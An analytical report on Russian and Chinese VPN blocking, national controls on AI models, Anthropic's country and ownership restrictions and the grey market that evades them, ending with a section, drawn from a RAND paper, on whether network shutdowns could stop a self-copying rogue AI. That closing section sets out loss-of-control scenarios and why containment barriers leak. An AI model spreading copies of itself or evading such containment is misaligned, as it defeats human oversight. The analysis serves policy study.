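The Levada Centre, an independent polling organisation, found that 23 percent of Russians used a VPN in early 2022 and about 25 percent until 2024. The share had risen to 36 percent by the start of 2025, after the slowdown of YouTube, and was the same in March 2026. Re: Russia adjusts this figure to 45 percent or more, on the grounds that people are reluctant to admit VPN use during an official campaign against it. A figure above 40 percent is plausible but depends on that correction. Even the uncorrected 36 percent is far higher than any credible estimate for China.

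Roskomnadzor said it had blocked 469 VPN services by the end of February 2026. Its filters detect several common VPN protocols by their traffic patterns, and its equipment also probes suspected VPN servers, as China's does. In late 2025 it began trying to block VLESS, a protocol that makes VPN traffic look like ordinary web browsing. Most providers responded by sending customers new settings.

In spring 2026 Shadayev told more than 20 companies that Russians use every day, including banks and marketplaces, that by 15 April they must shut out anyone using a VPN or risk losing tax benefits and their places on the approved list. Under the ministry's manual for detecting VPNs, a company should first compare the user's IP address with lists of Russian and banned addresses. Its app should then send one request to a Russian site and another to a foreign one, and compare the results to see whether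 a VPN is carrying only part of the traffic.

Companies can give the censor the addresses of VPN servers that its own filters may miss. When a customer opens a shop's site or app through a VPN, the shop receives the VPN server's address and can report it. By 16 April the digital rights group RKS Global had found VPN detection in all 30 Russian Android apps it examined, and tools for sending such data onward in at least 19. According to Podmoskovye Segodnya's *Серверы живут один-два дня*, Amnezia blames this reporting for a wave of blocks in the autumn, when some servers lasted only a day or two. The tools do not prove that the companies passed the addresses to Roskomnadzor, but the servers' short lives are consistent with it.

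### Overloaded filters and evasive providers

Russia's filters sit in the path of traffic, so a device that can't keep up must either delay everyone's packets or let some through uninspected. When the system overloads, it reportedly switches to a bypass mode that lets traffic through uninspected, and sites such as WhatsApp become reachable again without a VPN. Sources quoted by Forbes Russia blamed part of the load on Telegram's built-in proxy, which generates large amounts of meaningless traffic. China's QUIC filter also misses more traffic when it is busy.

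The ministry put the combined capacity of the TSPU devices at 382 terabits per second in 2025 and planned to raise it to 460 in 2026 and 954 by 2030. Re: Russia notes that the leading operators' declared capacity added up to only 132, so the devices nominally had ample spare capacity. However, total capacity is a poor guide to any one device, and inspecting a disguised VPN takes more computing than checking a name. Roskomnadzor denied in March that it was short of capacity, according to Expert's *Роскомнадзор внедрил ИИ в систему фильтрации интернет-трафика*.

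Some traffic bypasses the filters. In March 2026 Mediazona found that courts in Moscow and St Petersburg had begun to convict internet providers for letting this happen. Roskomnadzor's monitoring centre would open a blocked site, usually YouTube, over a provider's network and then look for a record of the connection on the TSPU filtering equipment. If the site opened and there was no record, the centre filed a report. This check is harder to fool than the earlier Revizor devices. The courts fined the provider in every case with a recorded verdict. Mediazona could not establish whether the providers had let traffic bypass the filters to please their customers or by mistake.

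Stricter filtering has also broken lawful services. On 3 April 2026 the apps of five large banks failed. Turnstiles in the Moscow metro stopped accepting bank cards, and staff let passengers through free to prevent a crush. An engineer at the security company RTM Group blamed an attempt to block VPNs, as did Durov. Roskomnadzor reportedly told Russian media to delete articles that blamed the blocking. It attributed another large outage three days later to a fault at Rostelecom.

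Downloads from Google's app store began to fail in mid-November 2026. Aleksei Fokin of RKS Global suspects that Roskomnadzor blocked a server that the store shares with YouTube. UA.News' *W Rosji pojawiły się problemy z pobieraniem i aktualizowaniem aplikacji* reports that his group could not connect to one such server from 9 percent of its measurement points. Google has also been retiring old servers in Russia, which makes users more likely to be sent to a blocked one.

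### The machine-learning filter

In November 2026 Forbes Russia reported that Roskomnadzor had spent 2.27 billion roubles, about $27 million, on a machine-learning system. The system filters internet traffic and supplements TSPU, according to Meduza's *Russia rolls out AI-powered Internet traffic filtering system* (2026). The information comes from the agency's own planning document, which does not name the model, though Mediasat, a telecoms news site, reports that the document rules out a large language model.

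Dmitry Kuteynikov of RKS Global described the system more modestly in TechRadar's *Russia turns to AI filters to hunt down VPNs in 2.2-billion-ruble crackdown*. The system is classed as "intelligent decision support" and has 101 users, so he infers that for now it helps staff decide what to block.

Kuteynikov's account fits the details better. A device that judged every connection automatically would hardly need 101 users. People could not approve each connection on a national network, but they could review a list of suspicious servers and send the confirmed addresses to TSPU, which would block them automatically. Both descriptions would then be partly true, because the model would influence what the filters do without being in the path of the traffic.

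Kuteynikov thinks the model estimates how likely a connection is to be a VPN from the size and timing of its packets, the length of the session and the company that hosts the server. These features remain visible even when a VPN disguises its protocol. Leonid Konik of Comnews Research thinks Roskomnadzor needs the system mainly to find copies of banned sites. Alexey Lukatsky of the security company Positive Technologies warns that AI could become a bottleneck at current traffic speeds.

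TechRadar connects the system with a report that traffic analysis misclassifies 5 to 6 percent of traffic. That figure comes from Kommersant's *Пропускная дееспособность* (2026), published in October, about a month before Forbes reported the new system. One unnamed source in the network industry estimated the error rate at the time, without explaining whether it was a share of all traffic or a share of blocks. Another source told the newspaper that the algorithms then in use were not AI, so the estimate does not measure the new model's accuracy.

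Small error rates matter because most traffic is lawful. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 connections use a VPN, and that a filter misclassifies 5 percent of the VPN connections and 5 percent of the rest. It would block 95 of the VPN connections and 45 of the other 900, so about a third of the connections it blocked would be lawful. Kommersant's network source suggested using a model only to flag suspicious servers, which a separate probe would check before anyone blocked them.

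An earlier draft of Russia's national AI plan aimed to block 95 percent of VPNs, but the ministry said in October that the current version did not include this. Meduza reports that the federal budget nevertheless sets aside 60 billion roubles for traffic filtering over three years, more than twice the 24.7 billion planned for 2022 to 2024.

### What the shutdowns cost

Zair-Bek cites a Kommersant estimate that Moscow businesses lost 3 to 5 billion roubles over five days in March 2026. OSW puts the losses at about 1 billion roubles ($12.5 million) a day, which matches the top of Kommersant's range, but it calls this figure preliminary and thinks the true cost could be several times higher. Neither estimate comes with a method, and both may have the same origin. At 1 billion roubles a day, three weeks would have cost about 21 billion, though companies presumably lost less as they adapted.

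Operators' traffic figures are more reliable. *Минус треть трафика в регионах* (Antipov, 2026) reports that mobile traffic fell year on year by 7.8 percent in the first quarter of 2026 and by 6 percent in the second. People in the industry thought it would otherwise have grown by 15 to 17 percent, so second-quarter traffic was roughly a fifth below the level they expected. In the Ivanovo region, traffic fell by 31.3 percent. SberMobile data cited by Aris show a steeper national fall of 22 percent in the first half, perhaps because they cover only that company's customers.

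Much of this use moved elsewhere. Landline traffic rose by 55 percent in the second quarter and outgoing voice calls by 27 percent. Operators' revenue held up because customers buy calls and data together, so subscribers bore much of the loss because they paid for data they could not use. These figures don't measure what couriers and small shops lost when customers could not reach them.

### Could Russia cut every foreign link?

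Iran cut the internet in January 2026, showing that a government can impose a long national shutdown. Zair-Bek argues that the government ignored the economic cost because it believed its survival was at stake. He writes that shutdowns the year before had cost Iran's digital economy hundreds of millions of dollars within a few weeks. Iran's foreign traffic passes through one or a few state-controlled gateways. Russia has thousands of operators and dozens of exchange points, which Zair-Bek thinks would make a uniform approved list far harder to impose there.

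However, the number of operators is a weaker obstacle than it was in 2018, because the state now has filters on their networks and can send all the filters the same order. Discarding everything bound for a foreign address also takes much less computing than searching for disguised VPNs, so overload would matter less. Some traffic would still leak through providers that bypass the filters. Most people could not use satellite service instead, since Starlink does not officially operate in Russia and its signal reaches only narrow strips along the border.

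Russia could cut foreign links without an approved list by leaving every domestic site open, as it apparently tried to do in the North Caucasus in December 2024, but some Russian services failed even then. The 900 approved services had to keep their servers in Russia, which should make them more likely to keep working if foreign links are cut, though Sberbank's failure in July shows that approved services can still fail. The list leaves out hundreds of thousands of smaller businesses, and Zair-Bek expects that extending it to the whole country would stop foreign trade and break supply chains and accounting systems.

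The mobile shutdowns are also a smaller test than they seem. OSW writes that mobile internet carries 50 to 70 percent of Russia's data, but Antipov's figures for the second quarter put it at about 17 percent. Most traffic runs over landlines, which people used during the shutdowns. Four large operators also dominate the mobile market, whereas thousands of companies provide landline service. Amnezia expects the restrictions to spread to landlines but cannot say when. Meduza's *Moscow and St. Petersburg residents report disruptions to mobile and home internet* (2026) describes trouble with both services on 23 November 2026 but gives no cause.

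Russia could probably cut most foreign traffic nationwide for a few days. No exercise has shown that it could do so for months while keeping banks, factories and airlines running. The government has taken some steps to prepare for a longer break. In early November Putin signed a decree that lets officials require data centres to reserve 10 percent of their space and computing power for Russian services, and *Vedomosti* reported that the reserve would go to services on the approved list.

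Russia also plans a control that does not depend on filtering, a state register of phones. From 1 April 2027, an unregistered phone connecting to a Russian network for the first time will be limited to emergency calls and Gosuslugi until its owner registers it. The ministry says this will not cause mass disconnections, because operators will register phones already in use, according to Prime's *Минцифры опровергло информацию о массовом отключениех связи* (2026). The ministry also says the register is meant to fight fraud and smuggling and could help against drones.

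In early December the ministry drafted a rule that would require domain registrars to disable a .ru, .рф or .su site within three hours of a demand from the security agencies, according to RZN.info's *Сайты в России смогут отключать за три часа по требованию силовиков* (2026). A registrar that refused could lose the right to manage domains. The site would also stop working under that name for readers abroad, including those with a VPN.

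## National borders around AI services and AI models, 2022 to 2026

China and Russia built their filters to control websites, messaging apps and VPNs. After the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT in November 2022, they also had to decide which AI services people could use. American companies restricted access too. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, offers its services in China, and Anthropic does not offer Claude in Russia. In autumn 2026, Anthropic's account checks probably kept more Russians from using Claude than Roskomnadzor's filters did.

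### A service, a file and an agent

Most people use AI as a hosted service, sending text to a model on a company's machines and getting text back. A model can also be copied as a file of weights, and anyone with the file and enough computing power can run it without contacting its maker. An AI agent is a program in which a model acts online by itself, for instance by opening web pages, running code or sending messages.

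Model weights come in large files, but many are small enough to download at home. Yandex used the weights of Qwen-2.5-32B, a Chinese model, to build its YandexGPT 5 Pro, according to *Russia's AI Law Puts Control Ahead of Capability* (Kuteynikov and Popovets, 2026). Qwen-2.5-32B has about 32 billion weights. At two bytes each, they take up 64 gigabytes, which a connection of 100 megabits per second can download in about an hour and a half.

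A network filter and the company that made a model can observe different things:

| | Network filter | Model's maker |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a hosted service | The service's name or address, and the amount of data | The account, payment, apparent location and text |
| Someone downloads published weights | A large encrypted transfer | Usually nothing |
| Someone runs the weights on their own machine | Nothing | Nothing |
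| An agent uses a hosted model | Connections to the service or to other sites | The account and the agent's requests |
| An agent uses downloaded weights | Connections to other sites | Nothing |

A filter in Moscow can find claude.ai in the server name field and cut the connection. It can't read the prompt or determine whether the user works for a Russian arms maker or a French newspaper. It can also block a site that publishes model weights, but other sites may host the same file, and an encrypted download of weights looks much like a download of a film or a game.

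The company that hosts a model can refuse one customer and serve another at the same address. But many people may use one approved customer's account, and the host may know nothing about them. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) points out that businesses also build models into internal tools and autonomous agents, which send requests automatically.

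Once someone has a model's weights, neither the network filter nor the model's maker can monitor what they ask it to do. If the model controls an agent, websites still receive the agent's visits, but no provider can stop the agent by closing an account.

### China regulates the companies that offer AI

People in China face two barriers to ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Supported countries and territories* omits China and warns that OpenAI may block accounts used outside the listed places. China's national filter also blocks the site. As with search and social media, domestic companies took the place of American ones. CNA's *AI giant Anthropic expands restrictions on Chinese entities* reports that the absence of American products helped Alibaba, Baidu and others grow, though some people in China still use VPNs to reach ChatGPT or Claude.

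China's main rules for domestic services are the *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services*, which the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, issued with six other bodies in July 2023. They apply to anyone who offers generated text, images or other content to the public in mainland China. The content must uphold "core socialist values". A provider whose service could influence public opinion must also carry out a security assessment and register its algorithm. If a foreign service breaks the rules, the regulator can have Chinese organisations take technical measures against it.

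The measures don't cover companies, universities or laboratories that use a model without offering it to the public. An engineering firm can therefore run a downloaded model for its own staff without registering it under these rules. China also controls social media through the companies that serve the public.

On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on AI. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft lists 23 AI technologies. It would restrict the deployment of certain models overseas, but foreigners could still use those models through a website, an app or an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. The draft exempts technology that developers have already made public through papers or open-source releases, and it simplifies licensing for open-source exports. Until a final list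 takes effect, companies must register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

The exemption for public technology reflects a practical limit. China could order a company to take its weights off a website, but it could not collect the copies that people had already made. The controls would matter more for models that Chinese companies have not yet published.

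### Russia drops its ban on foreign models

In March 2026 Russia published a draft AI law intended to cover the whole field, including people's rights, the duties of developers and businesses, and intellectual property. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that lawyers, businesses and even government-related organisations criticised it heavily. A narrower bill replaced it in June.

The newspaper Izvestia reported on 22 June that the government had by then also given up the idea of banning foreign models. According to Interfax, businesses would still be free to choose their AI, but the government would decide where organisations could use only Russian models. The technology site CNews names public administration, critical infrastructure and state information systems as the first candidates. Under the June bill, organisations in sensitive fields that already used foreign AI would have until 2032 to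 replace it, if they stored and processed all the data in Russia.

Whether a ministry can meet that condition with a foreign model depends on how it accesses the model. It can do so with a Chinese model that it has downloaded and runs in its own data centre, but not with Claude or ChatGPT if its requests go to servers abroad.

A complete ban would also have been awkward because Russia's own models depend heavily on Chinese ones. It would have had to specify how much extra training makes a Chinese model count as Russian. Besides Yandex, Kuteynikov and Popovets mention T-Bank and MTS AI, which built their models on successive generations of Qwen. Sberbank says it trains its GigaChat model from scratch, but its engineers say the design is modelled on that of China's DeepSeek.

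President Putin signed the law on 26 July, and it took effect on 1 September. It covers general-purpose models with at least one billion parameters (also called weights). A model of that size can fit in a two-gigabyte file and run on an ordinary laptop, so no inspector could find every copy.

The law relies mainly on rewards. A developer can apply for "sovereign" or "national" status for its model, which brings state support and perhaps a protected market. To qualify, the developer must be a Russian company and generate and store the model's answers in Russian-owned data centres in Russia. The model must also pass an assessment against Russian law and "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". In October the government had not yet adopted the rules for this assessment. Under the proposed rules, developers would disclose how their models and filters work, laboratories would test the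 answers and try to bypass the safeguards, and the Digital Development Ministry would make the final decision.

The law may also apply to foreign developers, because it covers models that people in Russia can use. But Russia has little power over a company that does no business there. It has more control over users' connections, at least on phones. Services on the approved list must keep their servers in Russia, so a chatbot that runs only on American servers becomes unreachable whenever a mobile operator switches to whitelist mode.

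### Anthropic checks who its customers are

Anthropic's list of supported countries, *Where can I access Claude?*, includes neither Russia nor China. For some time, companies from excluded countries could still get access through subsidiaries elsewhere. The Decoder, citing the *Financial Times*, mentions a growing number of Chinese subsidiaries in Singapore.

In September 2025 Anthropic extended the exclusion to organisations controlled by owners from unsupported regions, wherever those organisations operate. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) says this includes organisations more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by companies headquartered in those regions. The company argued that authoritarian governments could force such firms to share data or help intelligence services, and that the firms might use Claude for distillation, which means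 training one model on another's answers. An executive told the *Financial Times* that the change would affect revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars", CNA reports.

A new version of the policy took effect on 12 November 2026. 72news.ru's *Создатель нейросети Claude запретил доступ компаниям из России* (2026) reports that Anthropic checks where the user is, where the user's organisation is registered or headquartered, and who owns or controls that organisation. Employees of a Russian company may not use Claude even from a supported country. The rules also cover cloud platforms and authorised resellers, according to Vedomosti's *Anthropic ужесточила правила доступа к Claude для компаний из России* (2026), which notes that Anthropic was clarifying existing limits rather than imposing a first ban. Russian citizenship alone does not exclude anyone. A Russian who lives in a supported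 country and works for an independent local company may still use Claude, according to the-geek.ru's *Anthropic не вводила новый запрет на Claude для россиян* (2026).

Providers can apply finer restrictions than network filters can, but they can't easily check every fact those restrictions depend on. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every foreign national inside or outside the United States. Anthropic believed the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It turned both models off for all customers, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Mondaq's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls To Advanced AI Models* (2026) reports that Anthropic said it could not block only foreign nationals at short notice. A phone number or network address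 may suggest where a customer is, but it does not establish citizenship. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, according to Gokkoyun's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models* (2026).

The June order was also legally new because it treated remote access to a model as something the government could control in its own right. According to an article on Mondaq by the law firm Mayer Brown, an American rule of January 2025 had extended export controls to model weights, though the Trump administration chose not to enforce it. Three official opinions between 2009 and 2014 had held that using cloud software remotely was not an export. Unlike the June order, China's October draft restricts deployment abroad and does not restrict remote access.

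Providers that sort customers by location can also cause collateral blocking by excluding the wrong people. Anthropic's revised policy supports Ukraine except in five regions that Russia wholly or partly occupies. The company did not separate occupied areas from those under Ukrainian control, so people in the Ukrainian-held cities of Zaporizhzhia and Kherson also lost access, according to izvestia.kiev.ua's *ШІ-сервіс Claude більше недоступний у Запоріжжі та Херсоні*.

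### Did 90 percent of Russian users lose Claude?

Ivan Kopylov, technical lead at the Russian company MWS AI, gave the best-known estimate of how many Russians these checks affected. At the end of November he told the state news agency TASS that about nine in ten active accounts in Russia had faced some restriction, from a request for identification to a complete block. Fewer than 5 percent of the users whom Anthropic asked to prove their identity had succeeded, according to Vedomosti's *Около 90% российских пользователей Claude могли столкнуться с ограничениями* (2026).

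CNews' *До 90% аккаунтов из России потеряли доступ к ИИ Claude* (2026) and UA.News' *Nearly 90% of Russian users have lost access to Claude* described requests for identification as a loss of access in their headlines. A request for identification is not a block, but if hardly anyone passes the check, most people who receive a request may well lose their accounts, so the headlines could be close to the truth.

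The evidence behind the estimate is a bigger problem. MWS AI combined information from people in the industry, social media posts and a survey of paying users. People who have lost an account are more likely to post about it than people whose account still works. MWS AI also has a commercial interest, since it sells AI products to the same customers. Anthropic has not confirmed the estimate. Most Russian accounts plausibly faced restrictions, but nobody outside Anthropic can say whether the share was 70 or 90 percent.

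Enforcement began before the November policy, although CNews and UA.News link the restrictions to that policy. Vedomosti reports that Anthropic tightened its checks in August and September and that Russian users complained of mass blocks in October. Experts told the newspaper that Anthropic was preparing for its stock market listing and wanted investors to see it enforcing its own rules.

That enforcement could be expensive. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Customers It Flagged Accounted for 5% to 7% of Revenue* (2026) reports that Anthropic, in its filing for the listing, said 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers it had identified as breaking its usage policies or commercial terms. That is $1.66 to $2.33 billion, but it covers customers worldwide and several kinds of violation, so it doesn't show how much came from Russia. Sostav's *Anthropic могла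 заработать до $2,3 млрд на нарушителях правил доступа к Claude* (2026) adds that Anthropic keeps receiving money from violators until it finds them. Unlike a censor blocking a foreign company's customers, a provider therefore loses income by looking harder for violators.

### The grey market in access

Many Russians who could not use Claude directly bought access through someone else. UA.News' *Russian businesses are spending millions on underground access to ChatGPT and Claude* (2026) reports that Russia had almost no unofficial sellers at the end of 2025 and about 50 by August 2026. GPTunneL, a Russian company that offers many AI models through one service, estimated the sellers' total turnover at 100 to 150 million roubles a month (about $1.2 to $1.8 million) and expected it to double by the end of the year. Legal intermediaries, which typically buy access through their own companies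 abroad, took in about 700 million roubles a month.

These estimates come from one company with a stake in the market. The market participants whom Vedomosti cited in July valued Russian platforms for corporate access at about 3 billion roubles a year, whereas 700 million a month comes to 8.4 billion. The two estimates may cover different customers. Turnover also understates how much people use the models, because some unofficial sellers charge 70 percent less than the official API price.

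Some sellers can offer such prices because they run "farms" of accounts and share each subscription among several customers. Others connect through Chinese proxy services, some of which charge a tenth of the real price. A source at a cloud company told *Vedomosti* that these proxy services make their money by storing customers' questions and the model's answers to train their own models.

Intermediaries also sell a way past the identity checks by recruiting people on building sites and in factories to present their own documents for someone else's account. CNews says the recruits come from Armenia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan, Tajikistan and Uzbekistan, all of which except Belarus are on Anthropic's list of supported countries. A passport check confirms that a real person holds the document, but not who will use the account later.

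Customers take considerable risks for the low price. A request may pass through three or four intermediaries, any of which can copy it. Kopylov warns that a customer who pays for Claude may get a cheaper Chinese model such as Qwen or MiniMax. In September 2026 Anthropic reported that such operators were selling users' messages without their knowledge.

Large Russian companies also sought foreign AI. In 2026 Russia's National Payment Card System sought access to Claude Max and Codex Pro, and the supermarket chain Magnit bought licences for Claude Code. A company in Sberbank's group looked for a supplier of Claude, ChatGPT and other subscriptions.

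For an individual, the checks mostly make access harder, as the Great Firewall does. But resale undermines one of Anthropic's main reasons for excluding these customers. If an intermediary keeps thousands of Claude's answers and trains another model on them, some of Claude's ability ends up in weights that Anthropic doesn't control.

### Chinese models as a replacement

Russian companies can avoid both the identity checks and the grey market by using Chinese models. CNews reports that on Kodik, a Russian AI platform, the share of requests going to Chinese models rose from 15.4 percent in May 2026 to 38 percent in November. Kopylov said more than half of his company's contacts planned to use open Chinese models more over the next three months and were already preparing their own computing systems for them.

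Anthropic's restrictions explain only part of this. The Kodik figures cover one platform, and they start several months before the mass blocks. Price matters too. Aleksandr Danilov, head of the automation company Nodul, said DeepSeek Flash's API cost several times less than Claude Sonnet's. He also said businesses did not want to depend on technology that a geopolitical decision could take away. A company that uses DeepSeek through its API still has that problem, because the host could exclude it as Anthropic did. It can avoid this only by running the weights on machines it controls.

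How much capability a company loses by switching to an open-weight model depends on how far those models trail the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Sebastian Raschka, 2026) estimates from benchmark scores that on 3 December 2026 the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. By that measure, a Russian company that lost Claude and ran Kimi instead would have a model roughly as capable as the leading closed models of early September.

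Benchmarks don't measure everything customers pay for. Claude Code, for example, is a programming tool as well as a model, and a company that has organised its work around it loses time replacing it. Nikolai Nikitin, an AI researcher at ITMO University in St Petersburg, says Russian companies need modern foreign models for some research tasks. The grey market suggests that many customers still think foreign models are worth some trouble to get.

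Running the best open models also takes a lot of hardware. Kuteynikov and Popovets write that Russia can't legally buy advanced Western AI chips and that its own designs are years away. Russian developers use Chinese chips, along with Western ones bought before the export controls or smuggled in through other countries. Customs officers can stop some chips because they are physical goods. A company without enough chips must use a smaller model or rent computing from someone else, so it may fall more than three months behind.

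The gap would also grow if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, whether by choice or because the Chinese government refused them licences. Russian companies could keep using the versions they already had, but these would slowly become outdated. Anthropic can close a Claude account immediately, whereas neither the developer nor the government can withdraw a Chinese model that others have already copied.

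## Whether closing networks could stop an AI system that has escaped control

A downloaded model does nothing until somebody runs it. Security researchers also consider a harder case, in which an AI system starts copies of itself on other people's machines and coordinates them over the internet. Its developer could not stop it by closing an account. If nobody could find all the machines, a government might think of shutting down the network between them.

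Vermeer's RAND paper of November 2025 examines this idea. He defines a loss-of-control event as one in which an AI system operates outside human control and in ways neither its developers nor its users intended, and he calls that system a rogue AI. He considers only the most extreme case, in which the rogue AI has spread around the world or soon will, can act on physical equipment as well as computers, and can survive without people to maintain it. Officials have also concluded that it poses an imminent and catastrophic danger.

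That last assumption leaves out a difficult step. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes an exercise that RAND ran four times, in which participants played the US president's senior security advisers during a global cyberattack by rogue AI agents. They had to work out what the attack meant for the country before they could recommend a response. In a real attack, the system could keep spreading while advisers did this.

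Vermeer also considered only measures that would have worldwide effect and that the United States might take alone, at short notice. He therefore left out cutting the power to a data centre or isolating part of a network, although he thinks such local steps would probably be essential. He describes three methods of shutting down the internet, which a government could combine.

### Withdrawing the routes

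The first method uses BGP. The largest carriers, known as Tier 1 networks, own equipment in many countries and reach the whole internet by exchanging traffic with each other for free. If all of them withdrew their routes at about the same time, most of the internet would become unreachable. They could also refuse all routes from their neighbours. They could prolong the outage by ignoring withdrawals, as happened by accident during a large failure at the carrier CenturyLink in 2020.

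This would need the cooperation of nearly every Tier 1 company at once. No official list of them exists, and Vermeer thinks most are outside the United States. The US government could perhaps compel the American ones, which might isolate the United States but would leave much of the rest of the world connected. Vermeer also considers taking over the certificates that some networks use to check routes, but too few networks have adopted the strictest version of that system for this to have a wide effect. In a 2022 survey of operators who had joined a routing security scheme, only 15 percent had reviewed or tested the strictest version.

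Smaller networks would still be linked to one another, and the big content companies' private fibre doesn't depend on the Tier 1 carriers. Monitoring systems would also detect the sudden change, and some would automatically restore the old routes or filter out the new instructions. Vermeer thinks a highly capable AI could probably use the paths that remained.

Shutting down the internet would do immediate damage, because banks, factories, emergency services, traffic control and armed forces all use it. The shutdown would also leave the AI on the machines it was already running on, and people would have to organise its removal without the internet.

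### Switching off the directory

Vermeer thinks the DNS root may be an easier target, because nine of its twelve operators are based in the United States and the other three in friendly countries. If all twelve switched off their servers or gave false answers, resolvers would eventually fail to find .com, .org or any other top-level domain.

The twelve root server operators would have to act together and make the change on nearly 2,000 copies of their servers, many of them abroad. Even then, domain names would keep working for a while, because resolvers store earlier answers and some network administrators keep their own copy of the root file. Vermeer expects most lookups to fail after about a day. Russia built its national DNS for this kind of emergency, so Russian names might keep working inside Russia.

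This method's main weakness is that it would hurt people more than the AI. People need the directory to open a site such as example.org, but a program can connect without it if it already has the site's numerical address. The harm to people would be considerable, because losing the root would eventually affect every name, whereas the Amazon failure of October 2025 began with the DNS records of a single service.

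It might also work only once. If the United States used its influence over the root operators this way, even for a good reason, other governments would have a strong motive to build their own national copies of the root. Russia justified its 2019 law by citing the danger that a foreign power would cut it off.

### Cutting exchange points and cables

The third method is to physically disconnect the places where networks meet. Vermeer estimates that disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and important groups of undersea cables would disrupt a significant majority of internet traffic. Some regions might lose all connection to the rest of the world.

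Physically disconnecting the whole internet would take thousands of people at hundreds of sites, and nearly every government concerned would have to agree. Vermeer thinks there are too many exchange points for one country to destroy them all without foreign help. Private links between companies, domestic cables and satellites would still carry traffic. He concludes that nobody could complete the disconnection quickly enough to matter.

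A much slower internet could still hinder an AI system, depending on what the system needed to send. At one megabit per second, a 64-gigabyte model would take about six days to send, and one with a trillion one-byte weights would take three months. But a page of written instructions would arrive in a fraction of a second. Cutting the main cables might therefore greatly slow the AI in making new copies of itself but do little to stop existing copies from coordinating. It would also slow hospitals, banks and the people trying to find the AI.

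### Nuclear pulses and hunter programs

Vermeer compares the shutdown with two other last resorts. One is to explode nuclear weapons in or near space, so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics on the ground. A single explosion would produce a field of more than 75 percent of peak strength over only about 100,000 square kilometres. It would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States, and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. Even then, a windowless building with metal siding would reduce the field inside to a tenth of its strength outside, and data centres may have similar protection. Power grids would probably suffer more than the computers. Other nuclear powers might mistake the explosions for the start of a war and fire back.

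The other option is software. Vermeer describes "digital vermin", programs that would copy themselves widely and use up the computing power the rogue AI needed, and a "hunter/killer AI" that would seek out and delete it. The hunter would have an advantage because its operators could give it whole data centres, while the rogue AI would have only the machines it had taken over. But to win, the hunter might have to be nearly as independent as the rogue AI, which would make it hard to control.

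Vermeer considers these tools more likely to work than pulses or shutdowns, though he calls them highly speculative. He concludes that no existing method is likely to be reliable, that prevention is therefore essential, and that governments should plan together before a crisis. With agreements already in place, each government could act on its own territory, and the United States would have an alternative to acting alone.

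### What a censor has that an emergency response would lack

China's 74-minute block in August 2025, Russia's exercise in the North Caucasus and Iran's months of blackout have shown that parts of a plan to close networks are possible. Blocking all traffic is also easier than censorship, because the equipment doesn't have to separate banned traffic from lawful traffic.

But China and Russia had time to prepare. China designated its gateways in 1996, and Russia needed about four years after its 2019 law to cover the major providers. A government that started in the middle of an emergency would be closer to Egypt's position in 2011, when one provider stayed online for days after the shutdown.

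China and Russia could also give orders to their own network operators, but that power ends at the border. In 2018 Russia could not make Amazon or Google stop renting servers to Telegram. A worldwide shutdown would need every country with a lot of computing power to take part. Any country that refused would keep its economy running while the others stopped theirs, so each would have a reason to wait for another to shut down first.

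Closing a country's network borders would do little to stop an AI system that already had copies on both sides. China's national filter mostly doesn't inspect domestic traffic, so it could not stop a copy in Shanghai from communicating with one in Chengdu. Russia's filters do inspect domestic traffic, so they might be more useful for this purpose.

A government could try to limit the harm from a shutdown by keeping important services open. It would then have to tell one kind of encrypted traffic from another, as censors do, and Russia has struggled to do that even with VPNs whose designs are public. Allowing only services on an approved list avoids this problem, but Russia's list had only about 900 entries after more than a year of work. Such a list would also protect people only if the AI was not running on any approved machine. Russia's version was expensive even though it left most landlines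 working.

### One leak in five thousand attempts

Censors can also tolerate leaks, because most people give up on getting around the blocks or never try. A single leak could defeat efforts to contain an AI system if one escaped copy can make others.

Suppose that each attempt to get through a barrier succeeds independently with probability p. The chance that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 0.001 and there are 5,000 attempts, that chance is about 99.3 percent. The barrier would still stop 4,995 of the 5,000 attempts on average, which would be a good result for censorship.

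| Share of attempts that succeed | At least one success in 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | In 5,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 95.2% | Over 99.9% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.3% | 26.0% | 95.0% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 63.2% | 99.3% |
| 0.0002% (1 in 500,000) | 0.02% | 0.2% | 1.0% |

The first row uses Batke and Edelson's lowest estimate of the share of sensitive traffic that China's filter misses. The second row uses the upper limit that Xue and colleagues measured on two Russian home connections in 2022. Both rates concern ordinary requests for banned websites, so they are only an indication of how well existing equipment performs. To keep the chance of any leak over 5,000 attempts at 1 percent, a barrier could let through only about one attempt in 500,000.

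The same calculation applies to the operators who would have to carry out a shutdown. If each of Russia's more than 5,000 autonomous systems had a one-in-a-thousand chance of ignoring the order or missing a cable, at least one would almost certainly stay connected. The reason could be as ordinary as OBIT's in 2021, when it bypassed its filters to end its outages.

The weakest assumption in this calculation is that the attempts are independent. Attempts that look alike to a filter tend to succeed or fail together. If a rule blocks one message, it will also block 5,000 identical ones. In the extreme case, p is only the chance that the rule contains a mistake, and the probability of a leak stays at 0.1 percent however many attempts there are. Similarly, repeated attempts won't get anything through a cut cable. Operators who receive the same order through the same central system are not independent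 either.

Other departures from independence make blocking less effective. A person or program that can see which attempts failed can change the next one, so p may rise with practice. It also rises when equipment overloads, as happens with China's QUIC filter and reportedly with Russia's filters.

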